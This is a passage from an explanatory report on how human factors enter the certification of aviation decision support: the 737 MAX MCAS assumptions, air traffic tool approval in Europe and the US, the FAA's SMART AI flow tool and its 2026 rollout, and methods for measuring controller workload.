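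The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

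Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in the normal range of flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. According to the NTSB, the company relied on four assumptions that it used for flight controls on all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the controls in the normal way, and that this would take no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve heavy control forces by retrimming or by changing the configuration or flight conditions, and that they would follow any procedure they had memorised for the failure. If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and use the two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim.

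Boeing tested this in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would, and pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column and the dropping nose. But the engineers did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so the pilots received none of the other warnings that such a fault would set off. The test could show that pilots can deal with a moving stabiliser when little else is wrong, but not whether they would identify it among several simultaneous problems.

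Boeing also had to assume how fast pilots would respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that FAA guidance for flight tests often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Manufacturers seemed to have adopted those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so under that assumption it would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees before the pilot intervened. In the two accidents, the first movements lasted ten and nine seconds, or about 2.5 degrees each at that rate.

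The panel found no studies supporting the three-second allowance, which went back at least to a 1968 circular, written when pilots watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot expects nothing to go wrong. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer times, even for events they expected. The guidance required applicants to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they had no formal reason to ask whether it should be longer.

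The safety assessment also used a second piece of guidance in a way that was probably never intended. Boeing rated one MCAS failure condition as hazardous, with a limit of 1 in 10 million. The assessment counted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so the system itself had to meet a limit of only 1 in 10,000. The panel believed the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for calculating whether a system was reliable enough.

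### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's, and the first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and speed. MCAS did not push the nose down until the crew had retracted the flaps.

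The crew trimmed the nose up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the crew could not have learned from the manual why the flaps made a difference. The crew retracted the flaps again, and MCAS acted more than 20 times in the next six minutes. They countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and the crash killed everyone on board.

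Another crew had faced the same sensor fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their stick shaker also activated and their instruments disagreed, and MCAS acted several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way using manual trim.

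After the Lion Air accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The captain's sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the other, which again set off the stick shaker and made the instruments disagree. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly corrected the movement. After MCAS pushed the nose down again, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data are consistent with the crew having used them.

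The aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. With the electric trim disconnected, they would have had to turn a wheel by hand to rebalance the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that turning the wheel takes more force as speed and mistrim increase. It also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces. About 32 seconds before impact, two brief electric trim inputs occurred, consistent with the crew having restored the power. Five seconds later, MCAS acted once more, and the aircraft pitched down and crashed, killing everyone on board.

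The rating depended on almost every crew surviving the failure. The first Lion Air crew landed safely, so one can argue that the other crews should have done better, and the NTSB accepts that training and experience affect how pilots respond. But one safe landing shows only that the failure was survivable. Although three flights are too few to estimate a rate, two ended in crashes, which makes it very hard to believe that only one crew in 10,000 would fail. The Ethiopian crew apparently identified the right switches and still lost control, so recognising the fault was not enough.

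The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts and indications at once. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and the crews' real experience, in remarks quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The board compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes or find the right procedure. The board was working from preliminary accident reports, but its criticism of the simulator test, that Boeing had left out the other alerts, does not depend on exactly why each pilot acted as he did.

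### Why the rules did not catch it

Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply with 25.1302, so nobody designed human factors tests for it. This was a failure in the first two steps of the method. A function that works in the background seems to involve no crew task until it goes wrong. Boeing's engineers also did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, because the MAX's version differed in important ways and used the stabiliser, which normally trims the aircraft, to change how the control column felt. The panel believed the FAA would probably have demanded further analysis if it had known more about MCAS.

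The rules for modified aircraft made the omission easier. The original 737 dated from 1967, and under the Changed Product Rule Boeing mainly had to examine what was new on the MAX and what the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were neither new nor affected by the changes, but their false readings activated MCAS. The panel therefore recommended that applicants also examine existing parts that affect a change. This would matter for decision support tools too, because a new tool in an old cockpit may depend on data from a sensor that nobody has reassessed in decades.

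Older rules also remained in force for parts of the alerting system. Boeing argued that differences from the previous 737 could confuse pilots moving to the MAX. This argument is reasonable for pilots who know the older aircraft, but it doesn't apply to everyone who would fly the MAX. Air Canada, for example, had bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian 302 was among the new pilots who had gone straight to it. The panel found that the MAX complied with only some paragraphs of the current 25.1322. It did comply with the paragraph requiring alerts to be intelligible even when there are several, but this formal compliance had not protected either crew.

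The combined failure analysis had a different flaw, because it covered only the worst case. Boeing's engineers took this to be the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor while the other gave false readings. They had already rated that case as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not make the rating worse, and they did not update the analysis. They therefore missed that MCAS had made false readings from a single sensor far more dangerous, and that failure is much more likely than two at once.

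The design also changed after much of the safety work was done. MCAS began as a function for high speeds, and Boeing later extended it to low speeds. Boeing considered the high-speed case the critical one, so it did not update the safety assessment. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, assuming the crew would return the aircraft to trim each time. Nobody fully assessed the crew's workload with a false sensor reading and MCAS operating together, although Appendix D includes the effort of diagnosing and coping with malfunctions in workload.

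The FAA was poorly placed to notice. It had delegated many findings to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of 45, including 24 engineers, oversaw that unit. The FAA at first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, then delegated that too. The panel saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff making findings for the FAA, and it found very few human factors specialists in the agency's certification service. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand what MCAS did.

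The difficulty of predicting pilots' responses was known before 2019. In 2002, the FAA and industry reported in a joint study that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory.

### Better predictions or less reliance on them?

The two investigations proposed different remedies. The NTSB mainly wanted manufacturers to predict pilots' responses better. It asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then other manufacturers of large aeroplanes, to consider every alert that might accompany a failure and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also wanted validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and diagnostic aids that would show a crew which problem to deal with first.

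The Joint Authorities Technical Review also asked for realistic response times, but put more weight on removing hazards through design. It asked the FAA to re-examine every major hazard whose main protection was crew action, to see whether it was potentially catastrophic. Design changes are the better remedy where one sensor fault can lead to a crash unless the pilots intervene. A more careful trial would probably have shown that some crews respond late, and the sensible reaction would have been to add a second sensor rather than argue about the average delay.

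Designers of decision support, however, can take that approach only so far. They can stop a tool from using stale data or make it show when sensors disagree, but they cannot remove the pilot's response. The NTSB's request for validated predictions therefore matters more for these tools than it did for MCAS.

### What changed, and what remains open

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. The FAA's (2022) list of safety issues includes MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of trim it could apply. The redesigned version compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and lets the pilots counter it with the control column. These changes make safety depend less on pilots responding quickly and correctly, which is largely what the international panel had wanted.

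A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments for significant design changes, and these had to consider effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers had to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's input. The Act also provided for human factors research and for operational evaluations with airline pilots of varying experience, which addressed the concern that test pilots don't represent the pilots who will fly the aircraft.

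The Act's provision on alerts proved harder to apply. It barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying a large airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions. In December 2022, with two more versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, Congress exempted designs whose applications predated the Act. In return, it required safety enhancements to the MAX, including a better source of angle-of-attack information and a way to silence a false stick shaker. The exemption kept cockpits alike across the family, which has some value for pilots who fly several versions, but it also preserved the older style of alerting after two accidents in which crews had struggled with several alerts at once.

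In August 2024 the FAA adopted a system-safety rule that rewrote 25.1309. An advisory group had recommended such a change in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that the delay left applicants free to use "geriatric guidance". The rule brings American requirements closer to EASA's and tightens the treatment of failures that can stay hidden until a second one occurs. The accompanying circular, AC 25.1309-1B, replaces guidance from 1988. Under it, applicants whose safety analysis depends on crew action should verify that pilots will recognise the indication and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. This is better than assuming that pilots will respond appropriately, but "reasonable" still leaves a lot to the judgement of engineers and test pilots. The NTSB had asked for a validated method for making that judgement, which is a much larger task.

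The work on alerts has moved slowly. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop design standards for diagnostic aids (A-19-15) and then require the aids on large aircraft (A-19-16). Five years later, Holder (2024) reported in *FAA REDAC Subcommittee on Human Factors* that a project on standards for advanced alerting systems was still awaiting confirmation of its funding and might take several years. The agency's advisers called the current guidance "woefully out of date". Without those standards, the FAA could hardly require the aids, so both recommendations remained unfulfilled in substance in October 2024.

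The international panel had also asked the FAA to revise its 25.1302 circular to explain whether a manufacturer may apply the rule only to the changed parts of an older aircraft, and to call for operational pilots to take part in assessing related failures. The FAA still lists the 2013 version as active, so the step-by-step method is the same one that was available when Boeing left MCAS off the list.

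These gaps will matter for new automation. Holder describes a planned automatic take-off function that would raise the nose while the pilot continued to steer, keep the wings level and control thrust. The advisers were told that the FAA had no policy or guidance for such operations. If the function raised the nose too early or too far, the pilots would have to recognise the problem and take over within seconds, close to the ground. A manufacturer that relies on that response to show that the function is safe will need better evidence than a four-second allowance taken from flight testing.

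## Who checks the controller's part when an air traffic tool is approved?

A new air traffic tool has to work with a particular control centre's airspace, procedures, staffing and older equipment, and software that works well in one centre can cause trouble in another. Approval therefore focuses on the change to a running operation, whereas an aircraft manufacturer certifies one cockpit design for many airlines. The organisation making the change first assesses how the tool will affect its controllers. In Europe an outside authority may then examine that assessment, while in the United States the FAA largely examines its own work.

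### Europe: arguing that a change is safe

The main European law is Regulation 2017/373, which has applied since 2020. It governs changes to an air traffic control provider's "functional system", meaning its equipment, procedures and people. A provider that plans such a change must notify its authority and carry out a safety assessment.

Suppose a provider wants to add a tool that suggests a free level for a climbing aircraft. The assessment has to cover the software, the controllers who will use it, any new procedures, and how these interact with everything that stays the same. It also covers the switch to the new way of working and planned fallbacks, such as working with the tool off. The provider looks for hazards, such as the tool suggesting a level that another aircraft is about to cross and the controller accepting it. It then analyses the risk, reduces it where necessary, and specifies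 what it will monitor once the tool is in use.

The provider chooses the safety criteria and has to justify them. By default, the changed system must be as safe as the old one, although the provider can argue that later improvements will offset a temporary loss of safety, or that a permanent loss brings other benefits. Comparing the two systems is reasonable but requires a baseline. A provider that has never measured how often its controllers choose a bad flight level without the tool will struggle to show that they do as well with it.

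The regulation makes people part of what is assessed but does not say how to assess them. It sets no workload scale, no minimum number of controllers for a trial, and no general requirement for human-in-the-loop simulation. Its section on human factors in air traffic control deals with alcohol and drugs, stress, fatigue and rosters. These affect whether a controller is fit to work, but a fit controller can still misread a bad display. The cockpit rule, 25.1302, is much more specific about that kind of problem.

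The authority does not review every change. It chooses which to review based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. The provider needs the authority's approval before putting a reviewed change into service. Selective review keeps inspectors free for the harder cases, but their choice depends heavily on how the provider describes the change. A tool that looks like a small display improvement could escape review even if it alters what controllers pay attention to, much as MCAS escaped the human factors rule.

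Organisations that provide only flow management or another supporting service have a lighter task. They carry out a "safety support assessment", which must show that the service will behave as specified in the specified context. The air traffic control providers that use the service must work out what that means for aircraft separation.

### Europe: the equipment rules of 2023

Manufacturers used to declare that their own ground equipment met the European requirements. Regulation 2023/1768 replaces that system, in stages, with three routes. EASA certifies equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots, or helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions. An approved design organisation declares compliance for much of the equipment used in communication, navigation and surveillance. Most of the rest, including flow management tools, needs only a statement of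 compliance, which the service provider can issue itself. The companion Regulation 2023/1769 sets the conditions for approving the organisations that design or produce the equipment.

The level-suggesting tool would probably need an EASA certificate, because it helps to keep aircraft apart. EASA's founding regulation requires the design of such systems to take account of the limits of human abilities, so usability is part of the examination. But when EASA certifies a product, it cannot know how many aircraft a controller in a particular centre will be handling or which other screens the controller will have to watch. The provider still has to assess the change under Regulation 2017/373.

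### SESAR's human performance assessment

The most detailed European method for the human part comes from research. SESAR applies its human performance assessment to new concepts as they develop from an early idea into something that industry can build. The assessors describe the present and proposed ways of working, identify how the proposal could help or hinder the people involved, and study those points in trials. They then advise on whether the concept is ready for the next stage. Along the way they have to support four arguments:

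- The role given to people suits human abilities and limits.
- The technical system supports people in their tasks.
- Team structure and communication support them too.
- The project has considered the transition, including acceptance, skills, staffing and training.

For the level-suggesting tool, the first argument would require evidence that a controller can check a suggestion in the time available. The second would cover whether the display shows which traffic the tool has taken into account, and the third whether the planner still notices what the executive has cleared. Training comes under the fourth, and here European controller licensing rules do require conversion training when the safety assessment of a change concludes that controllers need it.

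SESAR's assessment covers human factors more fully than Regulation 2017/373 does, and it resembles the step-by-step cockpit method. But no law obliges a provider to use it, and it ends before the tool reaches a particular control centre. Projects at an early stage can also leave much of the assessment for later, as SafeOPS did with its go-around predictor. A provider can reuse SESAR's evidence in its safety case, but has to show that the controllers, traffic and procedures in the trials were similar enough to its own.

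### The FAA as operator and overseer

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization runs the American air traffic service. In 2005 the FAA created the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service to oversee it, but both answer to the same Administrator. European law requires the supervising authority to be at least functionally independent of the service provider. The American arrangement keeps oversight close to people who know the operation, but it also puts the staff who might advise against a new tool under an Administrator who may have promised to deliver it by a deadline.

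Under the Air Traffic Organization's safety management system, a panel assessing a proposed change describes the system, including the people in it, identifies hazards, and analyses the risk of each. If a risk is unacceptable, the panel finds ways to reduce it. The panel is supposed to include people who know the operation, which for a control-room tool should mean some of its users. The oversight office has to approve only certain matters, such as changes to separation minima and the measures used to control a hazard first rated as high risk. If the panel finds only low risks, the change may go ahead without that approval. A tool that could seriously mislead its users may therefore go ahead without it if no one on the panel thinks of that hazard.

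The FAA's acquisition rules also require programmes to consider human factors from planning through to operation, and its *Human Factors Design Standard* gives detailed guidance on displays, alarms and automation. Under the standard, automation should, for example, show users what it is doing, warn them when it has failed or degraded, and let them override it. A routing tool that followed this advice would show that a weather feed had stopped instead of continuing to recommend routes from old data. The 2025 guidance by Smith and colleagues adds advice for tools that use AI.

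A design standard binds a supplier only if the FAA writes it into the contract, and meeting the standard does not show that controllers will notice a bad recommendation when traffic is heavy. Showing that requires trials with controllers, preferably before the design is fixed. In the late 1990s, controllers objected to the displays of STARS, a new system for the facilities that handle traffic around airports, and the FAA had to rework the software, which took extra time and money.

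### Does the 2026 AI policy apply?

The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, which issued a policy on its own use of AI in an order dated 26 August 2026 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The order's effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". The order applies to all parts of the department and to AI on the department's information systems, so it covers AI tools that the FAA uses to manage traffic, although it doesn't mention them. It does not cover AI used by the companies that the department regulates, such as an airline's planning software or a manufacturer's cockpit equipment.

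The policy requires human oversight in every phase from design to retirement, and processes for monitoring accuracy, effectiveness and usefulness. The department must also involve stakeholders "early and often" before it deploys an AI tool, and list its AI uses publicly. But the policy sets no test that a tool must pass and no measure of how people perform with it. A person who approves every recommendation without reading it would arguably meet the oversight requirement.

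Stricter requirements may apply under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in 2025. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact and train its operators. The policy uses the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, human safety or critical infrastructure. A tool that recommends routes for airliners could well qualify, though the FAA could argue that its staff's judgement, not the tool's output, is the principal basis for each decision.

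The department's chief AI officer normally takes part in approving new and high-impact uses of AI. For FAA uses, the policy directs the officer to delegate that approval in line with the FAA's independent legal powers, so it adds little outside scrutiny to the agency's own process.

### What SMART recommends, and to whom

Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) is a test of these arrangements. In June 2026 the FAA awarded a 12-year contract for it, worth about $875 million, to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold similar software to airlines. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as part of a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the core technology of the national Command Center. Limited operations began on 21 September around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington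 International.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, schedules, flight paths and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends routes and departure times that would avoid the problem. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. Members of Congress have worried that it might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, but that term better describes chatbot errors. SMART is more likely to make an ordinary wrong forecast, which may be harder to notice.

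AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the tool's output and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said at the launch that the agency was already making "subtle trajectory changes" and sending weather advisories to the Command Center.

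Officials and the developer have stressed that people make the decisions. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, said "The machine never makes a decision" in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. This seems accurate about who has authority, but it is less certain that the people in the chain can judge what they approve. Buckendorf compared SMART to a chess aid that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead. A manager who cannot work out those later moves can check only that the first one looks reasonable. Having several reviewers may not help much if the later ones assume that the specialists in Washington have already found any errors.

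### How a flow decision reaches the controller

SMART helps to manage flows of traffic, not to keep aircraft apart, and it does not instruct controllers to turn or climb aircraft. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool "a planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for separation.

The traffic manager's decision still determines how much work the controller has to do to keep aircraft apart. Suppose 30 aircraft an hour enter a sector and each stays for 12 minutes (0.2 hours). The controller then has an average of 30 × 0.2 = 6 aircraft at a time. If a storm blocks a neighbouring route and the traffic manager sends another 10 flights an hour through the sector, the average rises to 8. With n aircraft, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could come into conflict, so a one-third increase in traffic nearly doubles the number of pairs, from 15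 to 28.

This overstates the extra work if most of the aircraft follow one another along the same route, since few of those pairs would get close. It understates the work if the rerouted flights cross the main stream, arrive in a bunch, or need the planner to agree new levels with the next sector. A human accepts the reroute, but that person is the local manager, not the controller who handles the resulting traffic, so the manager's decision is no evidence about the controller's workload.

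A good flow tool can also reduce workload by spreading out a peak or keeping aircraft away from a storm. Bedford said in June that Flow Management Data and Services, with SMART, would ease controllers' workload. He may be right, but if the FAA counts lighter workload as a benefit of the tool, it should also check whether the tool adds to workload, even though SMART is separate from the controllers' own equipment.

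The effect is probably small so far. The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, fewer than four a day. The effect on individual sectors would matter more if reroutes increased.

### Who took part, and what the FAA has published

On the day of the launch, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association said that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Some later criticism went further. The union did not call SMART unsafe, and the FAA may have consulted individual controllers without going through it. But the union represents both traffic managers, who use the tool, and sector controllers, who handle the traffic they send, so its absence removes an obvious way to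 learn from both groups.

In October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to suspend SMART. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that their letter cited several sources who said frontline staff had heard of the tool only days before the launch or not at all. The letter relies on unnamed sources and comes from one party. Officials told reporters that testing, employee training and assessments took place before the tool was used outside the Washington region. Both accounts can be true if the FAA trained the specialists who operate SMART but told the facilities very little.

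The airlines had a larger part. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes Delta's chief executive as saying that his company is "actively engaged in the development process". The department's AI policy calls for involving stakeholders early but does not define who they are, so the FAA could cite the airlines' involvement as compliance. Airline planners can judge whether a route saves fuel, but they are poorly placed to judge how it affects a sector.

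The FAA's published results have the same bias. The agency reports that the 180 rerouted flights saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. The results don't include how many recommendations SMART made, how many the managers rejected and why, or whether any accepted reroute overloaded a sector. Without the number of rejections, nobody outside the agency can tell whether managers were weighing the advice or just passing it on.

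The FAA's fact sheet, contract announcement and reported results include no human factors evaluation, such as a trial with traffic managers, a measurement of controllers' workload, or a test of what either group does when SMART is wrong. An internal safety assessment may well exist, since the agency's process calls for one. Airlines' experience with the company's earlier product, Flyways AI, is a weak substitute for a human factors evaluation, because a dispatcher plans one airline's flights and does not have to balance a whole region's traffic.

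### The expansion and the dispute since then

Six days before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). On 13 October, a group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments, performance standards and training for SMART. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they also questioned the choice of congested airspace around the capital for the first trial. Starting in a simpler region would have been safer, but it would have revealed less about how managers use the tool under pressure.

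On 10 November, day 50 of a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that control en route traffic. The shorter trial matters more for testing how managers use the tool than for testing its forecasts. The developers can test the forecasting model against years of recorded weather and traffic, but they have no records of how managers will treat its advice after finding it useful for several months. The 50 days also fell in autumn, so they missed most of the summer thunderstorms that put the most strain on flow management.

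Three days after the expansion, a failure in the FAA's communications network stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. The ground stop is not evidence against SMART, though its timing drew suspicion. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA ruled SMART out, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports Bedford's testimony that a contractor's technician had forced through a change to a router on a faulty fibre-optic line, which flooded the network with signals.

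It did add urgency to the lawmakers' question about what happens if SMART itself fails. For now, traffic managers can go back to the older flow system. This will be harder once Flow Management Data and Services has replaced that system, especially for managers used to the recommendations. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked about such outages and about the data behind the expansion. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI* adds that they cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. If employees did fear retaliation, the agency would have trouble learning about the tool's problems from the people best placed to notice them.

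Bedford gave the fullest public defence on 1 December, before a House subcommittee. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. The agency had expanded the tool because operators wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around it.

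In this account, the behaviour of airline planners matters too. If several airlines receive the same forecast and each files the same clear route around a storm, they can fill the sector along that route even if no traffic manager has accepted a recommendation. The FAA would have to look for that effect across airlines, since each flight plan could be sensible on its own.

Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmark. The separation makes it unlikely that a software fault in SMART could corrupt a radar display. It does not protect against a plausible recommendation that overfills a sector, because the extra flights would reach the controller as ordinary traffic.

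## Does decision support reduce workload, and how is that measured?

The FAA's Administrator expects SMART to reduce controllers' workload, and developers make the same claim for many other tools. The claim is hard to check because workload can't be observed directly. Researchers infer it from what people report, how quickly they do a side task or how their bodies react, and these measures do not always agree. Averages can also mislead, because a tool may reduce workload for most of an hour but increase it when traffic is hardest.

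### One score for the whole task

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people usually fill in after a task. They rate six aspects of it from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance, where a high number means they think they did badly. They then compare the aspects two at a time and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Six aspects make 15 pairs, so each aspect gets a weight between 0 and 5, and the weights add up to 15. If r is the rating of an aspect and w its weight:

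workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose a controller works 50 quiet minutes, then 10 minutes in which a storm disrupts traffic. A tool that suggests routes saves effort while the weather is stable. During the storm, its suggestions keep going out of date, and the controller has to check and reject them. The ratings below are invented.

| Aspect | Weight | Quiet, no tool | Quiet, with tool | Storm, no tool | Storm, with tool |
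|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 55 | 35 | 75 | 90 |
| Time pressure | 4 | 40 | 25 | 75 | 95 |
| Effort | 3 | 50 | 35 | 75 | 85 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 2 | 30 | 25 | 50 | 60 |
| Frustration | 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| **Weighted score** | 15 | 45 | 30 | 70 | 85 |

The first score, for example, is (5×55 + 4×40 + 3×50 + 2×30 + 1×30 + 0×10) / 15 = 675 / 15 = 45. Averaged over the hour, the tool reduces workload from 49 to 39, or by about a fifth. During the storm, the most dangerous ten minutes, it raises workload from 70 to 85. An evaluator who reported only the average would miss this increase and recommend the tool.

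In a real trial the controller would probably fill in the questionnaire once, at the end, and the score would depend on how strongly the storm affected their memory of the hour. The weights also vary from person to person, so two people who give identical ratings can get different scores. Some researchers drop the weights and simply average the ratings.

### Measures taken along the way

Researchers in Bedford, England, developed the Bedford scale for test pilots to rate how much spare capacity they had during a task. The pilot first answers up to three questions: whether it was possible to complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without a reduction. The pilot then chooses a rating from 1 (insignificant workload) to 10 (the pilot abandoned the task), within the range set by those answers. Spare capacity is the right thing to measure if the concern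 is an unexpected failure, but pilots have to estimate a reserve that they may not have needed. A single rating also doesn't show what used up the rest of their capacity.

Instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) is quicker and can follow workload as it changes. Every few minutes, a prompt appears and the controller rates the current workload from 1 (underused) to 5 (excessive). ISA would probably have picked up the storm's effect on workload. But busy people ignore prompts, so the missing ratings are likely to fall where workload was highest, and an analysis that excludes unanswered prompts may miss the peak.

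The time someone takes to answer can itself serve as a measure of workload. Answering is a secondary task, which people put off when the main job needs all their attention. A slow answer therefore suggests that they had little capacity left, but it can also mean that they were talking to a colleague.

Researchers can record physiological signals such as heart rate, eye movements and brain activity continuously, without asking participants questions. These signals are harder to interpret, since a heart beats faster for reasons other than mental effort. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023) add in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* that worn sensors can disrupt normal work and cause discomfort, while cameras raise privacy concerns. Combining methods can reduce some of these weaknesses. In one trial, SESAR JU, the partnership behind the European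 research programme, used a heart-rate monitor alongside ISA ratings.

Counting aircraft is the easiest substitute for measuring workload, and providers rely on it when they limit how many flights may enter a sector. Pang and colleagues asked retired controllers to rate their workload from 1 to 7 while they handled simulated arrivals at Phoenix. A model predicted the ratings better when its inputs included how close the aircraft came to one another as well as how many there were. Earlier research they reviewed found that even a few aircraft can overload a controller if they interact in complicated ways.

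### Work that moves instead of disappearing

When a machine takes over a task but a person remains responsible for the result, the person has the new task of monitoring the machine. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues call this an authority-responsibility mismatch in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. They are writing about electric air taxis, but the same applies to a controller who is accountable for a tool's bad suggestion.

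Checking and data entry take time as well. Suppose a controller needs 30 seconds to work out a new route. Checking the tool's suggestion takes 15 seconds, and keeping the tool's data up to date takes another 6 seconds per decision. If the controller rejects a share r of the suggestions and then works out the route anyway, the average decision takes 21 + 30r seconds. The tool saves time only if r is below 0.3. With one suggestion in ten rejected, a decision takes 24 seconds, 6 fewer than without the tool. With six in ten rejected, as might happen in a storm, it takes 39 seconds, 9 more than without the tool.

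A controller can easily regain the workload saving by not checking the tool's suggestions. Workload scores and decision times would improve, but neither would show that the controller had stopped guarding against the tool's errors. A workload result therefore means little unless the same trial also measures how many bad suggestions people catch.

Decision support can also leave users with the hardest work all at once. If a tool handles routine traffic and returns the cases it cannot solve, its user must resolve them, often with little time and without the understanding gained from managing the situation up to that point.

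### Why too little work is a hazard

A person with very little to do gets bored or drowsy, looks at the display less often, and may react slowly when something happens. The resulting low NASA-TLX score looks like success because it is what the designers wanted. ISA is a little better at identifying this problem because its lowest rating means "underused" rather than "comfortable".

Neogi and colleagues point out that the much-cited Fitts report called humans poor *passive* monitors, so people may still monitor well if a design keeps them involved. A controller who still makes some decisions has a reason to look at the traffic. It is difficult, however, to leave people enough work to stay engaged in quiet periods without overloading them in busy ones.

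### One controller doing the work of two

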